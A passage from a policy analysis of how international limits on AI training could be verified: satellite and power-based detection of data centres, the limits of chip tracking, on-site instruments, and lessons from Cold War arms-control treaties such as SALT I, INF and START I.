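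The test therefore included no data centre between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier could begin to fail at any size in that range, and four misses are too few to show that it would always fail at smaller sizes.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the test, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were only ten, a classifier that normally missed a quarter of large sites would still have had about a 6% chance of finding them all, whereas a perfect score on 100 sites would be strong evidence. They also give no false-alarm rate. A high detection rate is useful only if the program also rejects most warehouses and factories, since a program that flagged every building in a country would find every data centre.

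The 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of open research. It suggests that data centres of that size can be detected, but it doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure is a reasonable working estimate, but a government should not base a treaty on it without further tests.

Newer chips would also weaken a limit set by power. With 10 MW, an owner could run 10,000 H100s, about 12,400 H100-equivalents at Stargate Abilene's ratio of compute to power, or roughly 50,000 at the ratio Epoch AI expects in Google's 2028 building at Omaha. Even if satellites could find every site above 10 MW, the compute an owner could keep in an undetected building would therefore grow about fivefold.

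### What could a missed site train?

Whether a limit of 10 MW is good enough depends on the training threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second with 16-bit numbers. If developers reach 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes and thresholds.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
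|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | 790 years |

These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's maximum speed. If the chips ran at half of that maximum, each training run would take only about two-fifths as long.

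Satellites would be most useful for enforcing a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the level that Miotti et al. and Aguirre propose. The largest site that satellites would miss would need about eight years to break the ban. However, this protection would weaken as chips improved. If 10 MW could support 50,000 H100-equivalents, the same training run would take about 19 months. A developer might also connect several sites. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could finish in under ten months if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. That is difficult at present because the chips must exchange a lot of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods that need less communication will make limits harder to enforce.

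Satellites would leave a serious gap in enforcing the 10²⁵ FLOP limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, because a data centre with 1,000 H100s would probably go unnoticed and could exceed the limit in less than a year. A satellite search could not verify compliance with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A thousand H100s could exceed that limit in a month, and even the hundred in a container could do so within a year.

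Limits on computing speed apply however long a site has been running. Aguirre's ban begins at about 50,000 H100s, or roughly 50 MW, so satellites should be able to find an ordinary site that breaks it. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything faster than about 5,000 H100s, or roughly 5 MW, a size that Clymer's test did not cover. The two proposals would require licences from about 500 and 50 H100s respectively, which is far too few to police by satellite.

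Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres would be the first part of an agreement to fail as thresholds fell. They expect monitoring chips at known sites to remain feasible, because a lower threshold would add work without requiring a different method. They also expect tracking new chips to remain feasible, because so few factories make them. If that tracking worked from the day an agreement began, a hidden data centre could contain only chips sold earlier, so it matters how many of those chips are unaccounted for.

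### Chips that nobody has located

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the sites on its map held 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, a figure quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The mapped share has since risen to 46%. Most of the unmapped compute is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and many smaller ones.

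Ownership records cover more of the world's supply of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's figures, say that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch AI does not list separately, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

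Even if the bound is correct, it is not very reassuring. A million H100s in one place could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. They would need about 1,000 MW, roughly as much as the largest AI data centres now known, and would be very hard to conceal. Splitting them among many small sites would make each site harder to find but training more difficult.

The bound may also be too low, because researchers have not followed each of the 15.7 million "traced" chips to a building. Epoch AI estimates total sales mainly from manufacturers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For example, it uses such estimates to attribute about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft. Nvidia itself discloses only that its four or five largest customers together account for about half.

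For xAI, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the capacity of the company's known data centres, so any xAI site it had not discovered would be missing from both the map and the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the data do not show which country the chips are in. A hidden data centre could therefore contain chips that belong to a well-known owner.

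Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute. Evidence from indictments and press investigations accounts for nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate is a less certain allowance for undetected smuggling.

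Epoch AI's main ownership figures do not count these chips as Chinese. Many may be in data centres that are easy to see from space, since their owners needed to hide the chips' origin rather than the buildings. But if China joined an agreement and declared only its legal purchases, inspectors who relied on sales records would start with a large undercount of its chips.

### Deliberate concealment

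A state breaking an agreement would probably try to hide the site itself, and there is little public research on how well that would work. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not believe a verifier could confidently rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe their conclusions as very uncertain. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to help find hidden data centres, especially if inspectors can then visit suspicious places. But they warn that sites would be hard to find with the available methods if they were underwater or otherwise well hidden and their operators kept strict secrecy.

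The most detailed public study considers the seabed, where cold water can replace much of a data centre's cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, and estimates that such a site would draw 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft's Project Natick, which had 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 0.24 MW. A partly submerged data centre near Shanghai, built by the Chinese company Highlander, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

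Teague and colleagues find that existing technology could supply the power and cooling, but that maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but nobody could repair the failed ones until Microsoft raised the capsule. Large training runs need constant attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would add considerable cost and delay.

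An underwater site would be hard to detect once it was running. Optical and radar satellites cannot see through tens of metres of seawater. Teague and colleagues calculate that the heat reaching the surface would usually be indistinguishable from natural temperature changes, except in shallow, calm water. Even SatVu's HotSat-2 would not solve the problem, because it lacks the pair of infrared bands that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

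Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres. The microphones would therefore usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. A single microphone would also have trouble distinguishing the hum from that of ships, wind farms or pumping stations. Teague and colleagues suggest that an agreement could let the parties place microphones near each other's coasts or survey the seabed with underwater vehicles. Either measure would be closer to on-site inspection than to satellite monitoring in the consent it required.

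Building an underwater data centre would be much easier to notice than running one. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, and estimate that only 20 to 30 could lay the power cables such a site would need. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the data centre's pressure-resistant hulls. Satellites already monitor shipyards, and radar can help find ships that have switched off their tracking transponders. These methods would not help if builders had finished before monitoring began, but ships would probably keep returning to the site to make repairs. The estimates are rough, and nobody has tested these methods on a hidden underwater data centre.

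Teague and colleagues think a state breaking an agreement would be more likely to hide a data centre on land than underwater. They expect that underground data centres, and those disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, would be easier to maintain and would attract less attention during construction. Such sites might be easier to detect than underwater ones once they were running. They calculated heat and sound only for underwater sites, so their ranking of the alternatives is a judgement.

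An undeclared cluster might be in a hidden room of a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest borrowing a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency called design information verification, in which inspectors check that a nuclear plant matches the design its owner has declared. Satellite images could show whether a data centre's outer dimensions were correct, but someone would have to go inside to compare the rooms with the plans.

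### Records, sensors and people

Electricity records could help where images are ambiguous, because data centres draw large amounts of power steadily through the day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Scher and Thiergart expect a similar pattern in thermal images, with a working data centre staying within a narrow temperature range all day.

A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 MW, but it would not necessarily know that the customer was training AI. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and thought this was probably an undercount. Koopmanschap and Barten note that other industrial sites, such as aluminium smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, also have steady demand. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. There would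 be little hope of picking out a 100 kW site, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of a similar size.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite images and electricity records as independent sources, so a building that looks normal in images might still draw a suspicious amount of power. That would be useful at 10 MW, but both signs weaken as power falls, and a 1 MW site is likely to go unnoticed in both. Utility records also exclude electricity that a data centre generates for itself, as xAI has done on a large scale. Foreign inspectors could get the records only with the utility's help. If the suspected government controlled the utility, the inspectors would have to trust documents from the party they were checking.

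Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal a hidden data centre, whatever its building looks like, because data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. Trade records can also provide evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips by that route. It is good evidence that one country's records omitted equipment, but it does not identify the buildings where the chips ended up.

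The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* lists further records that investigators could compare, including building permits, requests for grid connections, orders for generators and cooling equipment, and job advertisements for data centre staff. Several of these signs in one place would be more suspicious than any one alone. But many of the databases it lists are American or European, and investigators would have much less evidence in a country that publishes few records.

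Sensors on the ground can detect noise, vibration from fans and compressors, and electromagnetic signals from computers. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use similar methods to detect underground construction, where satellites are of little help. But the sensors must be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. Monitoring internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy exchange of data between chips during training takes place inside the data centre and little of it would be visible from outside.

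The best way to find the smallest data centres may be through people who know about them. Koopmanschap and Barten rate only one group of methods, human sources and documents, as even partly effective at 100 H100-equivalents, and only if the owner is not hiding the site. An engineer can report a few racks in an office as easily as a large hall. But a small site has fewer employees who might come forward.

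If Meta's experience is typical, a secret cluster of more than 16,000 chips would need attention several times a day, so its operator would have to trust a permanent staff as well as the people who built the site and delivered its equipment. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore make large secret projects riskier even if satellites never detected them. But an informant can be mistaken or dishonest, and a photograph of a 1 MW site would do little to verify a report because the building would look like many others. Inspectors would probably have to go inside to check.

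## Which limits on AI can be checked without going inside?

How far satellites could replace inspectors depends on what an agreement limits. Satellite images show buildings but not the chips inside or the programs they run, so rules about buildings would require the fewest visits, and rules about how companies use AI would require the most. The table compares six kinds of rule for sites above roughly 10 MW, since satellites would probably miss smaller ones.

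| Rule | What satellites can establish | What they leave open | What an inspector would add | Could satellites replace inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new sites above a given power | New construction and its approximate power | Cases close to the limit; whether the site is for AI | A look at the electrical equipment and chips | Mostly, if the rule covers all data centres |
| Duty to register sites | Whether a large building stands at each registered address; some unregistered buildings | What an unregistered building contains | A search of the building | Partly |
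| Shutdown of a site | Whether the cooling equipment is cold when the image is taken | Activity between images; whether the chips are still there | Seals, disconnected cables and a chip count | Mostly, if a brief restart would do little harm |
| Cap on chips or total compute | A rough range | The type and number of chips | Serial numbers and a count | Only for very large breaches |
| Cap on the size of a training run | Whether the site is large enough to exceed the cap by itself | What the chips are doing, and with which other sites | Logs, network layout and repeat runs | No |
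| Rules on how companies test or use models | Almost nothing | Almost everything | Interviews, code review and tests | No |

### Rules about buildings

Satellites are best suited to checking a ban on new sites above a given power. Large halls take months to build, so analysts would have many chances to photograph them. Analysts can also estimate a site's power without knowing which chips the owner will install. Sites close to the limit would be harder to judge. If the limit were 100 MW, an estimate of 140 MW would leave about a one-in-ten chance that the site was within it, assuming that Epoch AI's errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The parties to an agreement could treat much higher estimates as breaches and send inspectors only to the doubtful sites.

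The ban would be harder to enforce if it covered only AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to other kinds of computing, though AI's share has probably risen since. An owner could say that a new hall was for ordinary cloud services, and satellite images would rarely prove otherwise, because both kinds of computing need similar substations and cooling equipment. Liquid cooling suggests AI use, because some of the newest AI chips require it, but other AI chips, including some H100s, are air-cooled. Negotiators could avoid the problem by limiting all large data centres, but that would also restrict a lot of computing that nobody considers dangerous.

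The limit would also have to fall as chips became more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite growth in performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 100 MW limit would need to drop to about 24 MW after three years and 9.5 MW after five to keep compute constant. By then, satellites might miss new sites that exceeded the limit.

If sites must be registered, satellites can confirm that each registered address has a large building and may reveal large buildings missing from the register. But if the rule covers only AI data centres, someone will often have to look inside an unregistered building to know whether it should have been registered. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, starting at the factory. They point out that a register of all medium and large data centres would include hundreds of sites without AI chips, some of which run governments' classified networks.

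Satellites could do more to check an agreed shutdown. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verifiers could confirm a shutdown from the site's power draw and perhaps from thermal images, as long as they knew about any backup generators. A thermal image would cover only a moment, so its value would depend on how much computing the owner could do before the next one. Stargate Abilene could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 minutes if its chips ran at half their peak speed, but at that rate it would need more than 11 days to reach 10²⁷. A clear thermal image every few days could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require continuous evidence, such as readings from a meter on the power line.

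A cold data hall might be idle, or it might be empty because its chips have been moved and are running somewhere else. Inspectors could check that the chips were still there and put seals on the racks.

### Counting the chips

Checking a cap on chips or total compute takes more precision than satellites can offer. If an analyst estimated a site's power at 100 MW but knew nothing about its chips, the site could hold from 34,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents, given the usual error in power estimates and the differences between chips described earlier. A breach would be obvious only if the total were several times the cap.

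Inspectors could replace that range with a count. Wasil and colleagues propose that they record the chips' identifiers, compare the site's total computing speed with the limit and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the owner's list instead of all of them. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But an owner is more likely to break a cap by adding chips than by removing them, so inspectors should also choose racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the list.

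Owners might forge serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using the numbers for a first check, then verifying the identity of some of the chips cryptographically while they are switched on. It also describes a remote alternative to a visit, in which company staff show auditors the building, server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers over a secure live video link. Because the staff would still decide where to point the camera, a video inspection could provide good evidence that the declared chips were present but poor evidence that there were no others.

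### What are the chips doing?

Satellites could help enforce a cap on the size of a training run only by ruling out sites too small to exceed it. Even ruling out small sites is doubtful if developers can link them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 linked data centres with 5,000 H100s each, drawing about 6 MW apiece, do the work of one data centre with 100,000 H100s.

At larger sites, the verifier has to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so a data centre can switch between them without any change to the building. They differ mainly in timing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, whereas inference responds to user requests, which arrive irregularly. A photograph captures a single moment, so it can't show this pattern, and neither can a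 thermal image, because cooling equipment warms and cools too slowly.

Inspectors could instead ask the operator for a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. They would choose short segments at random and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the operator had probably done the declared work. The inspectors would then add up the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. The remainder should be too small for a forbidden run.

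The remainder could be large even at an honest company. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart say a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. That difference is five times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Repeat runs also require the operator to hand over its code and model, which may be among a country's most sensitive secrets. Baker and colleagues list the trusted data centres among the things engineers still have to build.

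Another approach is to arrange the network so that a large training run is impractical. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve users but could not usefully join a larger run. Inspectors would check the wiring and leave cameras to watch it, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under a year. However, it might prevent companies from offering services that involve images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

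The limit would also have to be high enough that a small cluster could not reach it quickly. Under the assumptions used in the earlier table of training times, 128 H100s working alone would need over six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴.

Rules on how companies test or use their models are the hardest to check by satellite. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting AI developers as well as data centres, to read code, check that safeguards are in place and interview key staff. Outsiders can already test a public model over the internet, but the developer may be using a different one internally. Inspectors would therefore need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. Some chips can run a model in a protected environment that confirms which model is running without revealing its contents. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security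 Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

Interviews could help enforce any of the six rules, because large AI projects involve so many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues think a group of employees might struggle to lie convincingly, but expect interviews to become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work.

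### Instruments that report from inside

Even a thorough inspection shows only what is happening while the inspectors are there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Instruments left on site could fill the gaps between visits by sending readings to a verifier elsewhere, but the host would have to agree to them and someone would have to install them.

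Sealed cameras are the most familiar option. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. In a data centre, cameras could show whether anyone had added or removed chips or changed the wiring, but not what the chips were calculating.

Network taps could provide some of that information. A tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a secure computer would check whether the sample matched the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every connection would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. Simpler taps further from the chips would intercept less data. Either kind would be useful only if the data were unencrypted or the operator shared the key.

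The chips could also provide evidence, because they already measure their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy. But the operator's software collects the readings and could send false ones.

More secure chips might sign their reports with a secret key. How quickly they answered messages from servers in known places might also show roughly where they were. But Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a state. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. If a serious flaw required new hardware, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

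With an external sensor, a regulator does not have to trust the operator's chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings as the chip trained 17 AI models, ran them, and performed 25 non-AI activities, including sitting idle. Their software distinguished the three categories with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. They acknowledge that the probe requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator.

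Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to test a proposal by Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors would record the current while the chip did its declared work, then leave the probe in place to flag any current that looked different. Kimpson's monitor had learned only from inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings of training. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

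These results are encouraging because they come from real hardware, but they cover one chip running a very small model. The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so software would have to combine the readings before anyone acted on them.

The method also depends on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, an error that inspectors would soon notice. It could be worse if the operator corrupted the recording, because the monitor might then miss training with no sign of failure. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chip was running during the recording, and return to make a new one when the declared work changed substantially.

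### Recognising training from a power meter

Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. A meter on a whole building's electricity supply would be far more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated whether such a meter could still detect the rhythm of training in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

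The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use of one. Its main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the peak power used for AI, and several small training jobs ran in the background. A simulated meter recorded the total power use 20 times a second for five minutes.

The difficulty is that the rhythm changes. An overheated chip or a congested connection can slow every step, so a detector that expects a fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research called Viterbi tracking:

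1. The software divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds.
2. In each slice, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It scores each frequency by the logarithm of its strength relative to the middle value for that slice.
3. It finds the path through the slices with the highest total score, choosing one frequency in each and subtracting one point for every step up or down between slices.
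4. It divides the total by the number of slices, and reports training if the result is higher than 99% of those from simulations in which the main job was inference.

A training run produces a high score because its rhythm is strong and usually changes gradually. Inference can fluctuate just as much, but it doesn't keep any one rhythm for long.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm wandered moderately. Disguising the training made it harder to detect, but the tracker still detected at least 87% of disguised runs within a day. The most successful disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

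The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, so ordinary electricity bills or hourly records would be useless for this purpose.

At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period, an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that accumulates evidence over many periods. It raised a false alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

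The main limitation is that the data are synthetic. The training model uses published measurements, and its developers say it resembles real power records. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and have not compared it with measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, a real meter could produce many more false alarms. The team plans to test the method on a large group of chips but does not yet have the equipment.

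Even perfect detection of this rhythm would not reliably identify training, because processing a large batch of documents can produce a similar cycle, as can the circuits that control a chip's power. The meter also can't measure the size of a run, which matters more for a training threshold. It could help enforce a rule that a site may only serve users. But at a site where some training is legal, an alarm would not show that anyone had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would still have to examine the records.

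### Could technology replace access?

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not yet ready. Writing in November 2024, they thought that chips able to report their location securely were at least two years away, whereas inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Engineers have not perfected a way to recognise training from outside a chip, but an inspector with enough access can read the code. The argument is convincing for chip counts but weaker for code because, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they read is what the chips are running.

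Better satellites would not help much with checking limits on training or testing, because the evidence stays inside the building. Instruments installed there could make visits rarer and less intrusive. A power meter, for example, reveals nothing about a company's code. But inspectors would still have to install the meter, check it for tampering and investigate its alarms, and it would be no use at a site that nobody had declared.

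Baker and colleagues describe six main ways to verify an agreement: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Of the six, intelligence work depends least on the host's cooperation. Even chips that report on themselves might need random inspections, unless engineers could make them tamper-proof.

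If engineers did succeed, technology could replace most visits to data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would not work without a regular licence from an international authority. The rules could be enforced wherever the chips were, so inspectors would not need to know their location. But governments would first have to be confident that every chip contained the mechanism and that nobody had built in a way around it. Inspectors would therefore need access to the factories that make advanced chips, of which Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20. Someone would also have to find and modify the millions of chips already in use.

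## What happened when arms control relied on satellites alone?

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1972 without allowing inspectors into either country. On 26 May they signed two agreements in Moscow. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited launchers for long-range missiles, and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against them. Researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory, according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Both agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites, alone.

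The two texts have the same rules on verification. Each party would watch the other with its own instruments, and would not interfere with the other's instruments or use deliberate concealment to impede them. But neither had to change its existing construction and repair practices, so a shipyard that already worked under cover could continue to do so. *SALT I* includes an American statement stressing how much the ban on concealment mattered for submarine yards and berths. If a picture raised doubts, the parties could discuss them in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

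### Limits that satellites could check

The SALT I negotiators limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles, because satellites could count them. Silos are reinforced shafts that take months to dig. Missile submarines take years to build, and they return to known ports. SALT I set no limit on warheads, which are small enough to store indoors.

| Rule | What satellites could look for |
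|---|---|
| No new fixed launchers for land-based long-range missiles after 1 July 1972 | Digging at new sites |
| Existing silos may grow by no more than 10–15% | The size of the shaft during rebuilding |
| At most 710 submarine launchers on 44 modern submarines for the United States, and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union | Hulls in shipyards and ports |
| At most 100 launchers for missile defence in each of two areas (one area under a 1974 protocol) | Launchers and radars within a known circle 300 km across |
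| New early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward | The radar's position and direction |

Even with such visible objects, the parties argued about what the pictures meant. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes a dispute over new Soviet silos. Satellites found the construction promptly, but establishing its purpose took much longer. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the agreement. Soviet officials said they were underground launch-control posts, and the United States eventually accepted this after gathering more intelligence.

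Another dispute arose because the parties had not defined a "heavy" missile. SALT I forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition. The United States announced its own, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile considerably larger than the light one it replaced. American intelligence could estimate the SS-19's size, but no measurement could prove a breach because the parties had not agreed on a limit.

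### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The best-known success of monitoring without on-site inspection came in 1983, when American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty restricted where countries could build early-warning radars, because one deep inside a country could also help guide missile defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty allowed.

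Satellites could establish where the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood and which way it faced, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule on early-warning radars depended on both. Photographs could not disprove a claim about the radar's purpose. In 1987 the Soviet government invited American members of Congress to visit, although the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. In 1989 it admitted violating the treaty, and it later dismantled the radar.

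The six years between detection and admission make Krasnoyarsk a weaker model for monitoring AI. The Soviet Union never finished the radar, so the delay did limited harm. A similar delay would matter more at a large data centre, where a forbidden training run might take only weeks. The satellite pictures were also not enough on their own to get the admission, which came from a new Soviet leadership that wanted better relations with the United States.

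### Why launchers were no longer enough

SALT I allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to modernise the missiles in their existing silos. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, which increased their warhead counts without requiring new launchers. A silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten, as many as the Soviet SS-18 could carry.

Analysts could still observe how many warheads a missile released in test flights. The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile at the most that type had released in a test. But much of the evidence came from telemetry, the radio signals that carry a test missile's performance data to its engineers, and the Soviet Union increasingly encrypted these signals. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, but the two sides could still disagree about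 which encryption did so. The US Senate never ratified the treaty.

Mobile missiles caused a different problem because they were hard to count from satellite pictures. A lorry carrying a missile can leave its garrison and hide in a forest, and two pictures taken on different days may show two launchers or the same one twice. In 1972 the United States dropped its demand for a ban on mobile land-based launchers, though it warned that deploying them would be inconsistent with the aims of SALT I.

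The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the road-mobile Soviet SS-20. Each side declared its missiles and let the other's inspectors check the declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed.

The parties to the INF Treaty also had to know that nobody was making new banned missiles. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) describes how the treaty relied on perimeter monitoring at two missile factories, one in each country. In perimeter monitoring, inspectors check what enters and leaves a factory without going into the workshops. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Both missiles left the factory in closed canisters, so a satellite picture of one on a railway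 wagon would not have shown which it was.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Its main limits were 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*. The treaty "attributed" a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the parties could calculate most of the total by counting missiles. Inspectors could visit bases to check that missiles carried no more than their attributed number.

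Inspectors also checked empty silos. Under *Annex 1* to the inspection rules, they confirmed the silo's position with a satellite receiver, and the host then opened the door to show that there was no missile inside. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) noted that on-site inspection had become a regular feature of arms control by May 1991.

Baker finds no known major failure to detect a violation under the stronger verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and its successor, New START, though successful cheating would not appear in the record. Baker also points out that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. The superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

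The INF Treaty also shows how evidence gathered from outside a country can fail to settle a dispute. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation, the two governments never resolved the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, reports that photographs of debris in Ukraine have since confirmed that Russia used the missile in the war there.

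### Opening the roofs

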